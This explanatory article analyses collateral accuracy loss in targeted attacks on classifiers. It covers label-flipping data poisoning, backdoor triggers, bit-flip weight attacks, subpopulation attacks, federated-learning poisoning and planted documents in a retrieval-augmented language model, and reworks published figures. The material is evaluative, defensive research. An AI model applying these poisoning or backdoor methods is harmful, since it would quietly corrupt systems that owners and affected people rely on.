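# Collateral accuracy loss on non-target inputs under adversarial attacks

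## Target inputs, non-target inputs and how accuracy is split between them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or one of many kinds of object for a photograph. Developers judge it by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, which they measure on a test set of examples with known answers that were not used in training. Some attackers want to greatly reduce this accuracy, while others want the classifier to fail only on a few chosen inputs, because its owner has less reason to investigate if it mostly works. Collateral accuracy loss is the drop in accuracy that this second kind of attack causes on inputs the attacker did not mean to affect.

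A classifier's overall test score can stay the same even when it gets almost all inputs of one kind wrong. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) attacked a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. It scored 87.6% on its test set both before and after the attack, but afterwards it labelled 95.7% of trucks as cars. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) similarly attacked a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They picked one group of patients at a time, by age, sex or both, and changed some of that group's pneumonia labels in the training data to "no finding". The model then missed more pneumonia in the chosen group, but they report no effect on its overall performance.

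The inputs an attacker wants misclassified are the target inputs (trucks, or X-rays of the chosen patients), and all others are non-target inputs. Target accuracy loss is the fall in accuracy that the attack causes on target inputs, in percentage points. Collateral accuracy loss is the corresponding fall on non-target inputs. Overall accuracy pools the two kinds of input, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost on each.

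### Where attacks enter

Training adjusts a classifier's weights, a large set of numbers inside it, until its answers on the training examples mostly match the known labels. An attacker can interfere with the training examples, the weights, or the inputs the classifier receives once it is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term data poisoning for attacks that insert or modify training examples. Both attacks above are data poisoning attacks.

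A trained model's weights are stored in computer memory as bits, and someone with access to that memory can change them. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) flipped 27 of the 88 million weight bits of an image classifier, and the classifier then labelled every picture of a hen as a goose.

An attack on inputs does not change the model. The attacker alters one input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to produce an adversarial example, which the model misclassifies. Every other input gets the same label as before, so collateral loss is zero by construction. Input attacks can cause collateral loss only when the attacker adds the same alteration to every input the classifier sees. Poisoning and bit flips change the model's weights, which are used for all inputs, so a change that affects how the model classifies hens may also affect how it classifies ducks.

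### What an attack leaves alone

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi et al., 2020) describes poisoning attacks using two distributions of inputs, where a distribution is a population of inputs and how often each kind occurs. The attacker wants accuracy to fall on the target distribution and stay the same on the clean distribution. The familiar kinds of attack differ in which inputs belong to each distribution.

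In an availability attack, the target distribution is all the data, so the clean distribution, which contains the non-target inputs, is empty. In a targeted attack, the target is a single input and the clean distribution is everything else. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the attacker plants in the model and later activates with a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Its target distribution is ordinary inputs with the trigger added, and its clean distribution is all the ordinary data. Adding the patch to a photograph therefore changes it from a non-target input to a target input. Jagielski and colleagues added the subpopulation attack, which targets a natural group of inputs larger than one example but smaller than the whole population.

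| Attack | Target inputs | Inputs to be left alone | Target's share of an ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All inputs | None | 100% |
| Class or subpopulation | A natural group of inputs | Everything outside the group | The group's share |
| Single-point | One input | Every other input | One input at most |
| Backdoor | Any input with the trigger | All inputs without it | Zero |

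The distinction between target and non-target inputs also applies to attacks on weights. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reviews several of these attacks. One aims to misclassify certain samples while preserving accuracy on the others, another affects only images with a trigger, and a third can send images from a single class, or from all classes, to a label the attacker chose. The paper also warns that methods built to misclassify many samples at once may sharply reduce accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on non-target inputs therefore still has to be measured, even when the attacker intends to preserve it.

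### Two meanings of "targeted"

Authors use "targeted" both for an attack on chosen inputs and for an attack that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, name these separately. Attack specificity describes which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and ranges from targeted (a specific set) to indiscriminate (any). Error specificity describes which wrong label the attacker wants, and is either specific (one particular label) or generic (any wrong label). *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the term "error specificity" because "misclassification" is ambiguous when there are more than two classes.

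Biggio and Roli note that using "targeted" for the choice of label can cause confusion, but the usage has continued. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) records it as a standard name for pushing examples from a source class into a class the attacker chooses. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) still uses "targeted" for a specific wrong class and "untargeted" for any wrong class.

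Whether an attack targets specific inputs is independent of whether it targets a specific label. An attack that makes a model classify hens as geese fixes both the inputs and the label. The subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues fixes the inputs but succeeds with any wrong label, which they call "class-untargeted". An attack that makes the model give every image the same label is targeted in its label but indiscriminate in its inputs. It leaves no non-target inputs, so its collateral loss is undefined.

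"Target class" means different things in different papers. Dahme uses it for trucks, the class that the model misclassifies. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses it for the label the attacker wants the model to give, and its success count leaves out test samples that truly belong to that class. A reader who applies Dahme's meaning to the second paper will look for the damage in the wrong class.

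The attacker's choice of label also affects what counts as success, but not which inputs are targets. The attack success rate is the share of target inputs (or of attempts) that give the result the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants trucks classified as cars, a truck classified as a bus adds to the target accuracy loss but not to the attack success rate.

### Splitting the overall loss

Take a test set and run it through the classifier before and after an attack. Score each input +1 if the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 if it made no difference. The average score over the whole set is the overall accuracy loss. Now sort the inputs into target and non-target, and let p be the share of the set that is target. The average over everything is then a weighted average of the averages over the two parts:

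overall accuracy loss = p × target accuracy loss + (1 − p) × collateral accuracy loss

This relation is simple arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any classifier and any attack if all three losses are measured on the same test set. It also follows from the formal definitions of Jagielski and colleagues, who treat each loss as the expected change in error given that an input lies inside or outside the target group.

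Suppose target inputs make up 1% of a test set, and accuracy falls by 80 points on them and by 0.1 points on everything else. The overall loss is 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.9 points. In a test set of 10,000 inputs, that is 80 new errors among the 100 target inputs and about 10 among the other 9,900. Someone who sees only that the overall score fell from 93% to 92.1% cannot tell this classifier from one that got slightly worse at everything.

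Solving the equation for the collateral loss gives (overall loss − p × target loss) / (1 − p). This formula is useful because many studies report overall accuracy and the result on target inputs but never test non-target inputs separately.

According to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), targeted attacks are insidious because they cause no significant drop in performance and are therefore harder to detect. The equation allows two explanations for a steady score. The attack may be precise enough to do little collateral damage, or the target may simply be small, which is no evidence of precision. A target that makes up 1% of the test set can lower the overall score by at most one point, even if every target input fails.

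The pneumonia study shows why accuracy on target inputs should be separated from accuracy on non-target inputs. Kulkarni and colleagues attacked men and women as well as narrower groups, and one of the two sexes must make up at least half of the patients. If accuracy for that group falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by at least 10 points unless accuracy for the other patients improves. The same arithmetic applies to the study's main measure, the share of pneumonia cases that the detector misses, but the group's share must then be counted among patients who have pneumonia. The claim that overall performance was unaffected is much easier to accept for small groups than for half the population.

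The study's evidence for selectivity, the degree to which the damage stays within the target, has a related weakness. The study computes ν, which measures how far a group's results drift from the pooled results as the attacker flips more labels. When women were the target, ν was 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men, which the study presents as high selectivity. But the pooled figure is an average over both sexes, so if women do worse than average, men must do better than average, even if their own miss rate also rose. With more than two groups, the measure can reveal spillover, as it did when an attack on patients aged 60 to 80 gave a ν of 2.54 for them and 1.74 for those aged 40 to 60.

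### Where the new errors fall

A small collateral rate applies to a large number of inputs. The target share of new errors makes this visible. It is the part of the overall loss that falls on target inputs:

target share of new errors = p × target accuracy loss / overall accuracy loss

In the example, the target share of the total accuracy loss is 0.8 / 0.899, or 89%, so most of the loss falls on the target, as the attacker intended. If the collateral loss were 1 point instead of 0.1, the attack would still look selective, because the target would lose 80 times as many points as the other inputs. But there would be 99 new errors outside the target and 80 inside it, and the target share would drop to 45%. At a collateral loss of 3 points, it would be 21%.

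If the target makes up a fraction p of inputs, most of the new errors fall on it only when the target loss is more than (1 − p)/p times the collateral loss. Attacks on rarer targets therefore have to be more precise. The factor is 99 for a target that makes up 1% of inputs and 999 for one that makes up 0.1%.

The two rates describe the risk to an individual input, and in the example of 80 points against 1, that risk is still far higher for a truck than for a car. The target share describes where the mistakes are, which matters more to an operator who has to handle all of them. The target share also depends on the mix of inputs. Patients aged 60 to 80 made up 23% of the X-ray collection Kulkarni and colleagues used to train their detector, but 39% and 41% of the two outside collections they also tested it on. The same accuracy loss on these patients would lower overall accuracy nearly twice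 as much in the outside collections, so a target share from one test set does not apply to a hospital with different patients.

The "new errors" here are net, because each input that the attack corrects cancels one that it spoils. Collateral loss can therefore be negative. Jagielski and colleagues found this in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Averaged over the five groups of reviews that suffered most, the attack lowered accuracy on the target group by 2.9 points and raised it on all other reviews by 0.29 points. They had divided the reviews into 100 clusters, so a typical target was about 1% of the data. On those figures, the attack would have raised overall accuracy by about a quarter of a point. That improvement is small enough to be chance, but it would still have hidden the damage to the target group. The target share is not meaningful here because its denominator,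 the overall loss, is negative, so one has to report the two losses separately.

### Test sets with no target inputs

If p is zero, the target term vanishes and the overall loss equals the collateral loss. This is normally the case for a backdoor, because an ordinary test set contains no triggers. Accuracy on that set (clean accuracy) therefore measures collateral loss well but does not measure target loss. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must be rare in normal operation or users will start to notice, so attackers have a reason to choose one that ordinary data will not contain. To measure target loss, evaluators have to make a second test set by adding the trigger themselves, which they can do only if they know what it is.

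Natural groups can also be missing from evaluation data. In the pneumonia study, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group, with a ν of 3.85. In the two outside collections, which contain no children, ν for the youngest group fell to −0.87 and −0.08. The study attributes the drop to the missing patients. An evaluator using only those collections would not have detected the vulnerability.

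### How small a loss a test set can show

A measured accuracy is an estimate from a sample. If the measured accuracy is a and the test set has n inputs, the standard error is the square root of a(1 − a)/n, a formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends when each answer is scored as right or wrong. An accuracy of 93% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably within about half a point of 93%.

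Target loss is usually easy to detect. At 93% accuracy, the standard error on 100 target images is 2.6 points, ten times that on a 10,000-image test, but a fall of 80 points is still far larger. Collateral loss is harder to detect, since a change of 0.1 points is well within the standard error of a 10,000-image test. It helps to run both models on the same images and look only at the answers that changed. If ten images went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the attack almost certainly did some harm. If 200 got worse and 190 got better, the net loss is still ten images but could easily be chance. Retraining a neural network tends to produce the second pattern, even on identical data, so Jagielski and colleagues averaged every experiment over three training runs. The standard-error formula does not account for this variation between runs.

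The formula also assumes that test inputs are independent. Related inputs, such as several questions about one passage of text, provide less information than the same number of independent inputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for this could make standard errors more than three times larger.

A test that finds no collateral effect does not rule one out. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) studies a language model that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers planted 100 documents, each aimed at one question, and then asked 100 unrelated questions. None of the planted documents was retrieved for any of them. The square-root formula doesn't work here because it gives an error of zero when the rate is zero. The study instead uses a Wilson bound, which can handle rates near zero, and gets an upper limit of 3.7%. It adds that establishing equivalence would require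 larger samples and limits fixed in advance. That caution is warranted because, in the worked example, a collateral loss of 3.7 points would produce more than four errors outside the target for every one inside it. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% by the same method would take about 3,800 unrelated questions without a single failure.

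## A traffic sound classifier that stops recognising trucks

Dahme's attack targeted a whole class, making a vehicle classifier label nearly every truck as a car. The data are about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of them, trams 6.3%, trucks and buses 2.7% each, motorcycles 2.6% and bicycles 2.3%. A small neural network classifies each recording from its spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time.

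The attack is label flipping. Dahme relabelled some truck recordings in the training data as "car" without changing the audio, then trained the network three times at each level of label flipping, using different random seeds.

| Truck clips relabelled | Share of all clips | Overall accuracy | Trucks labelled as cars (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100%) |
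| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100%) |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4%) |

The 48 flipped labels were only half a percent of the training set, but they were 26% of the roughly 182 examples from which the network could learn what a truck sounds like.

### What the class-share bound covers

Dahme argues that the attack is hard to see because trucks are a small share of the data. If that share is β, misclassifying every truck lowers overall accuracy by at most β, whatever the network or attack. In the preprint, Dahme calculates the drop as 3% × 96%, or about 2.9 points, and says this is smaller than the variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation.

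In the identity from the previous section, the target term cannot exceed the trucks' share of the test set, but the collateral term can. An attack that made the classifier miss every truck and also cut accuracy on everything else by 5 points would lower overall accuracy by about 7.6 points, nearly three times the supposed bound. The bound assumes zero collateral loss, so it can't be used to show that an attack caused none. But if overall accuracy falls by more than the target class's share of the test set, some of the damage must lie outside that class.

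Zhao and Lao, in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2022), point out a tighter limit on the target class's contribution to the overall accuracy loss. An attack cannot lower accuracy on a class by more than the clean model's accuracy on that class. If the clean network recognised only 40% of trucks, missing all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

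### The missing 2.6 points

With 48 flipped labels, Dahme reports no drop in overall accuracy. If the clean network had recognised nearly all trucks, missing 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by 0.027 × 95.7, or about 2.6 points, to 85%. Either the clean network already missed most trucks, or the attack made it better at recognising other vehicles.

If nothing changed for other vehicles, the clean network recognised at most about 8% of trucks. If it had recognised more, the overall score would have moved by at least 0.1 points. The score of 87.6% is consistent with this, because a program that answered "car" to every clip would score about 84%. That program would have a truck-to-car attack success rate of 100% without any attack. Trucks may also be hard to tell from cars by ear. In *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring* (2023), 20 untrained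 listeners heard clips from another traffic collection and labelled 61% of the trucks as cars.

On the other hand, Dahme puts truck-to-car errors before the attack at about 0%. If that is right and the clean network missed most trucks, it must have labelled them as trams, buses, motorcycles or bicycles, which seems unlikely when the training data contain about 30 cars for every truck. But this is the only one of the four error rates without a confidence interval, and Dahme never reports the clean network's accuracy on trucks.

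Accuracy on other vehicles can improve because a network that no longer outputs "truck" cannot misclassify a car as a truck. The reported percentages fit a test set with 39 trucks, which implies about 1,440 clips in total, including about 1,200 cars. If the clean network labelled 37 of those cars as trucks, then misclassifying 37 more trucks while classifying those 37 cars correctly would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

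The published figures are therefore consistent with either an attack that destroyed the network's ability to recognise trucks or a network that could barely recognise them beforehand. Accuracy on trucks before the attack would distinguish the two, so a study of a targeted attack has to report it. Dahme recommends using a confusion matrix, a table of which classes the model mistakes for which, to detect the attack. A confusion matrix for the clean network would have shown how well it recognised trucks before the attack and settled the question.

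The small number of trucks matters less for the main result, because even the lowest plausible success rate would mean a severe failure. Each truck accounts for 2.6 percentage points of the attack's success rate, and the Wilson interval for 37 errors in 39 trucks is 83% to 99%.

Collateral loss is much less certain. When the number of flipped labels rose from 48 to 192, truck errors stayed at 95.7% while overall accuracy fell by 1.2 points. At most 4.3% of trucks were still classified correctly with 48 flipped labels, so trucks can explain only about 0.1 points of that fall. The other 1.1 points, or roughly 16 clips, are either collateral loss or chance variation between runs. Dahme treats the fall as statistically indistinguishable from no change. That may be fair with three runs at each number of flipped labels, but an experiment that small could easily have missed a collateral loss of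 this size.

The 2% dose also reportedly flipped 192 labels, although the training set has only about 182 truck clips. The 192 may have been calculated as 2% of 9,600 rather than counted from actual changes. If Dahme relabelled every truck clip in the training set, the network never saw an example marked "truck", so its failure to recognise trucks would be expected. The preprint has one author and tests one compact network, and Dahme accepts that larger or more regularised models might respond differently.

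### A trigger that made no difference

In a second version of the attack, Dahme also stamped a 12 × 12 pixel white square in the corner of the relabelled spectrograms as a backdoor trigger. The network labelled 94.87% of trucks as cars whether or not the square was present, whereas a working backdoor would have caused it to mislabel only trucks with the square. Overall accuracy was 87.44%.

For a backdoor, any recognition lost on ordinary trucks is collateral loss. Clean accuracy barely registered it because trucks are so rare.

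Dahme argues that relabelling 26% of a small class leaves too few good examples for the network to learn to recognise trucks, so it classifies them as cars with or without the square. But about 134 correctly labelled trucks remained, nearly three for every poisoned one, so the shortage must be relative to the thousands of cars. Class imbalance seems to help attackers in general. *RPP* (2026) describes backdoor experiments that relabelled images from rare classes as the most common class, and imbalanced datasets were more vulnerable than balanced ones at the same poisoning rate.

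The results do not show whether the network learned to respond to the square, because it already classified 37 of 39 trucks as "car" without it. Stamping the square on buses or trams would have tested this.

### An attack built to spare the other classes

Dahme's attack includes no measures to protect accuracy on other vehicles. Zhao and Lao designed theirs to ruin accuracy on one "victim" class while preserving it on the rest, and they measured the change in accuracy for each class separately.

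Zhao and Lao ran their main test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They took a trained classifier and trained it further on data that was half poisoned. The poisoned images came from all ten classes, but only the trucks, the victim class, were mislabelled, as "airplane". Zhao and Lao altered the other poisoned images to strengthen the features of their true class, so that the classifier would keep recognising those classes after further training. For comparison, they also tried plain label flipping, both on poisoned images from every class and on trucks alone.

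The table gives losses in percentage points. The averages and the target class's share of new errors can be calculated from the per-class results if all classes are the same size.

| Attack | Loss on trucks | Average loss on the other nine classes | Largest loss on another class | Target share of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip labels in every class | 18.4 | 14.5 | 32.7 (deer) | 12% |
| Flip truck labels only | 8.0 | −0.6 | 2.7 (dog) | not meaningful |
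| Zhao and Lao's attack | 51.1 | 0.5 | 5.3 (deer) | 93% |

Flipping labels in every class reduced accuracy on trucks more than on the average class, but trucks accounted for only 12% of the new errors, slightly above their 10% share of the images. Overall accuracy fell by about 14.9 points, more than the 10 points that misclassifying every truck could explain. Flipping only truck labels did not harm the other classes but had little effect on trucks.

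Zhao and Lao's own attack was far more selective, but its average loss of 0.5 points includes a 7.1-point gain in accuracy on airplanes. That gain would be expected from a model that now answers "airplane" more readily, even if it is no better at distinguishing airplanes from other classes. The average loss on the remaining eight classes is 1.4 points.

They also attacked one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet and lowered its accuracy by 62 points. Losses in the other classes were harder to control on ImageNet. Those losses also matter more when the target class is such a small part of the dataset, because an average loss of 0.06 points in the other classes would be enough to put half of the new errors outside the target class.

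### Label flipping in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send a server only the resulting changes to the model. The server never sees the labels, so a dishonest participant can flip them unnoticed. Papers on this setting call the relabelled class the source class and report its recall, the model's accuracy on that class.

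In an early study, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had some of 50 participants relabel CIFAR-10 dogs as cats. When 40% of them did so, accuracy on dogs fell from 69.2% to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the images, so their loss alone should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. It fell by 3.9, so accuracy on the other nine classes must have risen by about 3.4 points on average. A model that never predicts "dog" cannot mistake a cat for one, and the same effect could have hidden the loss of accuracy on trucks in Dahme's experiment.

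The figures in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) are easier to interpret because the paper reports the error rate before the attack. The model sorts simple drawings into ten classes, and the attackers relabel circles as donuts. Without an attack, the model labelled 3 of 500 test circles (0.6%) as donuts, and overall accuracy was 97.62%. When every participant relabelled all their circles, the model labelled 97.8% of test circles as donuts, and overall accuracy fell to 87.92%. Circles are a tenth of the test set, so the extra donut errors account for 9.72 points, almost exactly the observed fall of 9.70, which leaves almost no collateral loss. The failure was plainly visible in overall accuracy because circles are nearly four times as common in this test set as trucks are in Dahme's recordings.

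Relabelling fewer circles had much less effect. Relabelling 64.3% of the circles in the training data made the model misclassify 12.6% of test circles as donuts, and relabelling 21.4% had no effect. In Dahme's experiment, 26% was enough for almost total failure. The two results are compatible, because Perifanis and Pavlidis started from a model that already recognised circles well, and the participants retrained only its last layer. Their test may also understate the danger, since the original model had been trained on 403 of the 500 test circles. Still, Dahme's figure of 0.5% of labels cannot serve as a general threshold.

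The share of dishonest participants is no better as a measure of dose, because the effect depended on how much of the source class the attackers relabelled. The attack that had no effect involved half of the participants, who happened to hold few circles, while the one that turned 12.6% of circles into donuts involved three in ten.

Attackers can also interfere with how the server combines contributions. In *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*, Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) relabelled one of 17 types of electrical signal as normal and scaled up the attacker's contribution until it overrode the others. With a tenth of the participants dishonest, accuracy on that type fell from about 96% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other types stayed consistently high. The paper gives no overall accuracy for this attack, but we can estimate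 it from the identity. Another of the paper's attacks cut accuracy to 5.88%, or one in 17, which suggests that all types are equally common in the test set. Losing one type would then lower overall accuracy by about 5.6 points, which an operator might well notice.

Many studies report F1 instead of accuracy, but F1 can also hide a targeted failure. It combines recall with precision, the share of a model's answers for a class that are correct. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tested label flipping on two network traffic datasets. With a standard defence called Krum, source-class recall on one dataset fell from 86.3% to 54.0% as the share of dishonest participants rose from 5% to 25%, while F1 barely changed, from 0.974 to 0.975. On the other dataset, also with Krum, recall fell from 60.2% to 0.2% as the dishonest share rose from 10% to 25%, while F1 fell from 0.84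 to 0.71. The paper does not specify how it averages F1 over classes, but a pooled average would give a rare class little weight.

Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* uses it to argue that indiscriminate label flipping damages all classes, not just a few, because macro-F1 fell along with accuracy. On handwritten digits, the worst-hit model lost 7.05 points of accuracy and 7.16 of macro-F1. That both measures fell proves little, since the ten digits are about equally common and failure on a single digit would also lower both. The near-equal size of the two falls is better evidence, because if a perfect model began to label every 7 as a 1, accuracy would drop by about 10 points and macro-F1 by about 13. The gap is far wider for rare classes. If Dahme's clean network had recognised trucks perfectly, losing them would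 have lowered macro-F1 by about 17 points and accuracy by less than 3.

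## Attacks on a subpopulation of the data

Dahme's trucks had their own label, so a table of results by class would have shown the damage. A subpopulation attack targets a group that has no label of its own. For example, a program that sorts photographs of faces into "male" and "female" has no separate class for older men with beards, and its developers may never check how accurate it is for them. Jagielski and colleagues introduced the attack in a 2019 workshop paper, which also formally defined collateral damage.

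### The filter function and the two losses

The attacker first picks a filter function F, a rule that returns 1 for every input in the target group and 0 for every other input. Let f be the model trained on clean data, f′ the model trained on the same data plus the attacker's examples, and y the correct label of an input x. The two losses are then

target damage = E[ 1(f′(x) ≠ y) − 1(f(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1 ]

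collateral damage = E[ 1(f′(x) ≠ y) − 1(f(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0 ]

These formulas express target accuracy loss and collateral accuracy loss. 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. E is the average over the population of inputs, and the condition after the bar restricts that average to inputs on one side of the filter.

Collateral damage depends on how the attacker defines the target subpopulation. If an attack on men over 60 also makes the model fail on men aged 58, the extra errors count as collateral, even if the attacker welcomes them.

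Jagielski and colleagues define subpopulations in two ways. FeatureMatch uses annotations, such as a person's race, gender and education. ClusterMatch doesn't need annotations. The attacker trains a model on similar data, records how it represents each input internally, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the inputs into groups of similar ones, usually 100. Clusters built from the last layer of a network were much more vulnerable than clusters built from raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost 32.7 points of accuracy when built from the last layer and 18.7 when built from raw pixels.

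The attack is again label flipping, except that the attacker adds mislabelled examples instead of changing the labels of existing ones. The poisoning rate α is the number of added examples per genuine example in the target group. At α = 1, the training data contains about as many wrong labels as right ones for that group.

The procedure itself does not protect other inputs, so Jagielski and colleagues rely on the filter function for that. If the group is well separated from the rest of the data, the model can learn a different answer for it without changing its answers elsewhere. Their 2019 paper illustrates this with a linear classifier, which divides inputs with a straight line. The line can move to misclassify one group in the example without harming any other prediction, but no line can misclassify another group without changing the answers for a large part of the data.

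The argument is plausible, but the first measurements only partly supported it. On census records, Jagielski and colleagues found that clusters lost more accuracy than annotated groups, as expected, but collateral loss was also higher for clusters. It reached 3.1 points for the most damaged cluster, compared with 0.9 points for the most damaged annotated group.

### Most of the errors fell outside the target

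The full version of the study covers four datasets: CIFAR-10; UTKFace, face photographs that the model classifies by gender; UCI Adult, census records from which it predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000; and IMDB film reviews. Jagielski and colleagues split each dataset into three non-overlapping parts. The victim trains on the first, the attacker builds groups and mislabelled examples from the second (the auxiliary set), and the third is for testing. The attacker sees only the auxiliary set. The parts hold 7,000, 7,000 and 6,054 images for UTKFace, and 25,000, 25,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

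The table gives average losses in points for the five clusters with the highest target loss, at α = 1 and over three trials. The last column is the target share of new errors, calculated from those averages.

| Dataset and model | Cluster's share of training data | Target loss | Collateral loss | Target share of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, last layer retrained | 0.7% | 13.2 | 0.3 | 23% |
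| UTKFace, all layers retrained | 0.5% | 38.5 | 2.9 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.5% | 32.7 | 1.4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, large network (VGG-16) | 0.7% | 61.6 | 1.3 | 26% |
| UCI Adult, small network | 0.6% | 34.3 | 1.4 | 12% |
| IMDB, last layers retrained | 1.4% | 2.9 | −0.29 | not meaningful |
| IMDB, all layers retrained | 1.1% | 12.9 | 0.53 | 21% |

In every row where the share is meaningful, at least 74% of the lost accuracy fell outside the target. The share was highest for the face model with all layers retrained. A typical target cluster would have about 33 images in the test set, and the attack would make the model misclassify about 13 more of them, along with about 175 more of the other 6,021 images. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the attack would add about 45 errors inside the target and 129 outside.

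Jagielski and colleagues describe collateral loss as typically around 1.5 points, which is small by the usual standard. A face in the target cluster was still 13 times as likely to be newly misclassified as a face outside it, and for the large CIFAR-10 network the ratio was 47. But when a target makes up half a percent of the data, the ratio has to be near 200 before most of the new errors fall on it.

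These shares assume that a cluster is equally common in the training and test sets, and they are calculated from averages over five clusters, not from each cluster separately. For UCI Adult, they also assume 7,841 training records, as in the 2019 paper. Neither the assumptions nor the averaging seems likely to change the conclusion. If the clusters were twice as common in the test set as in training, the target share would rise to 13% for the face model and 41% for the large CIFAR-10 network.

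Noise between training runs is a more serious concern. 38 mislabelled faces among 7,000 seem too few to cause 175 wrong predictions about unrelated faces, and retraining alone may account for some of those errors. The study gives no error bars for collateral loss. All the clusters were compared with the same clean model, so if that model happened to be unusually good, averaging over clusters would not correct for it.

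Still, for half of the face model's new errors to fall on the target, its true collateral loss would have to be about 0.2 points, so more than nine tenths of the measured 2.9 points would be noise. For the large CIFAR-10 network, about two thirds of the measured loss would have to be noise. Six of the seven collateral figures also show a loss, whereas pure noise should produce roughly as many gains as losses.

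The small gain on IMDB may be noise, since the standard error is 0.2 points even with 25,000 test reviews. The 0.3-point loss in the smaller face model was measured on far fewer images, so it could also be chance. The same attack on IMDB at α = 2 produced a collateral loss of at most 0.16 points, so there is no sign that the mislabelled reviews give a lasting benefit.

### The worst 1, 5 and 10 groups

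Jagielski and colleagues report accuracy loss on the target only for the clusters that lost most. With the large CIFAR-10 network, the worst cluster lost 73.8 percentage points, the worst five lost 61.6 on average, and the worst ten lost 51.8. For IMDB with all layers retrained, the figures were 20.4, 12.9 and 8.0. They do not give the average over all 100 clusters, which must be lower, possibly much lower.

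Whether the worst cases matter depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker willing to damage any group can look for a vulnerable one, so the worst cases show roughly what a lucky or well-informed choice could achieve. The average would be a better guide for an attacker who wants to harm a particular group, because they can't choose how vulnerable that group is.

Selecting the worst groups also exaggerates target loss. A face cluster has about 33 test images, so each image changes accuracy by about 3 points, and some of the 100 clusters will look worse than they are by chance. Collateral loss is measured on thousands of images and wasn't used to select the groups. The target shares in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, although a training run that went badly everywhere would raise both losses.

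The selection was stricter for some datasets than for others. To save computing time, the IMDB experiments sampled clusters at three levels of model confidence instead of attacking all 100. In the 2019 census experiments, only 31 clusters were a suitable size, so the worst six made up about a fifth of them.

### Demographic groups as targets

The study's fairness case targets annotated demographic groups. At α = 2, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% on the census data. On the face data, accuracy for the easiest group to attack, Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band, fell from 100% to 60%. Accuracy for White people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points when they were the target. The face model's only input is pixels, so Jagielski and colleagues conclude that it had learned to represent these demographic features without being trained to.

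The fall to 60% may partly reflect a very small number of test images. The worst-affected annotated group of faces lost exactly 40.0 points at each of three poisoning rates, as would happen if, for example, two out of five images were misclassified each time. The case study also does not report the collateral loss for each attack, so it shows that an attacker can harm these groups but not that the harm stayed within them.

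In pneumonia detection, poisoning the labels of one patient group can do more harm to a neighbouring group. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the effect with ν, which compares a group's results with the pooled results. When they poisoned the labels of female patients under 20, ν was −0.18 for that group and 1.99 for male patients of the same age, so the attack missed its target and harmed the male patients instead. Poisoning the labels of women aged 40 to 60 did affect them, but women aged 60 to 80 had a higher ν in both external X-ray collections. Separating patients by sex or at age 60 does little to help a network detect pneumonia, so an attacker cannot expect the damage to stay within such groups.

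Later attacks on fairness build in a limit on accuracy loss. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes one that aims to make a classifier less fair between two groups while limiting the effect on overall accuracy, with parameters that set the trade-off between unfairness and accuracy. Limiting the effect on overall accuracy is a weaker requirement than keeping collateral loss low.

### Why some learners cannot be defended

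Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, for one kind of learner, no automatic defence can stop a subpopulation attack. They assume that the data consist of k non-overlapping groups, that the learner can identify each input's group, and that there are only two classes. The learner is "locally dependent", meaning it gives a whole group one label, chosen by majority vote among only the training examples in that group.

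The attacker finds the smallest group in the training set and adds a copy of each of its examples with the label reversed. The group then has equal numbers of both labels, and nothing in the data indicates which half is genuine, so the learner can do no better than chance on this group. If the training set has n examples divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples, so the attacker never needs to add more than n/k.

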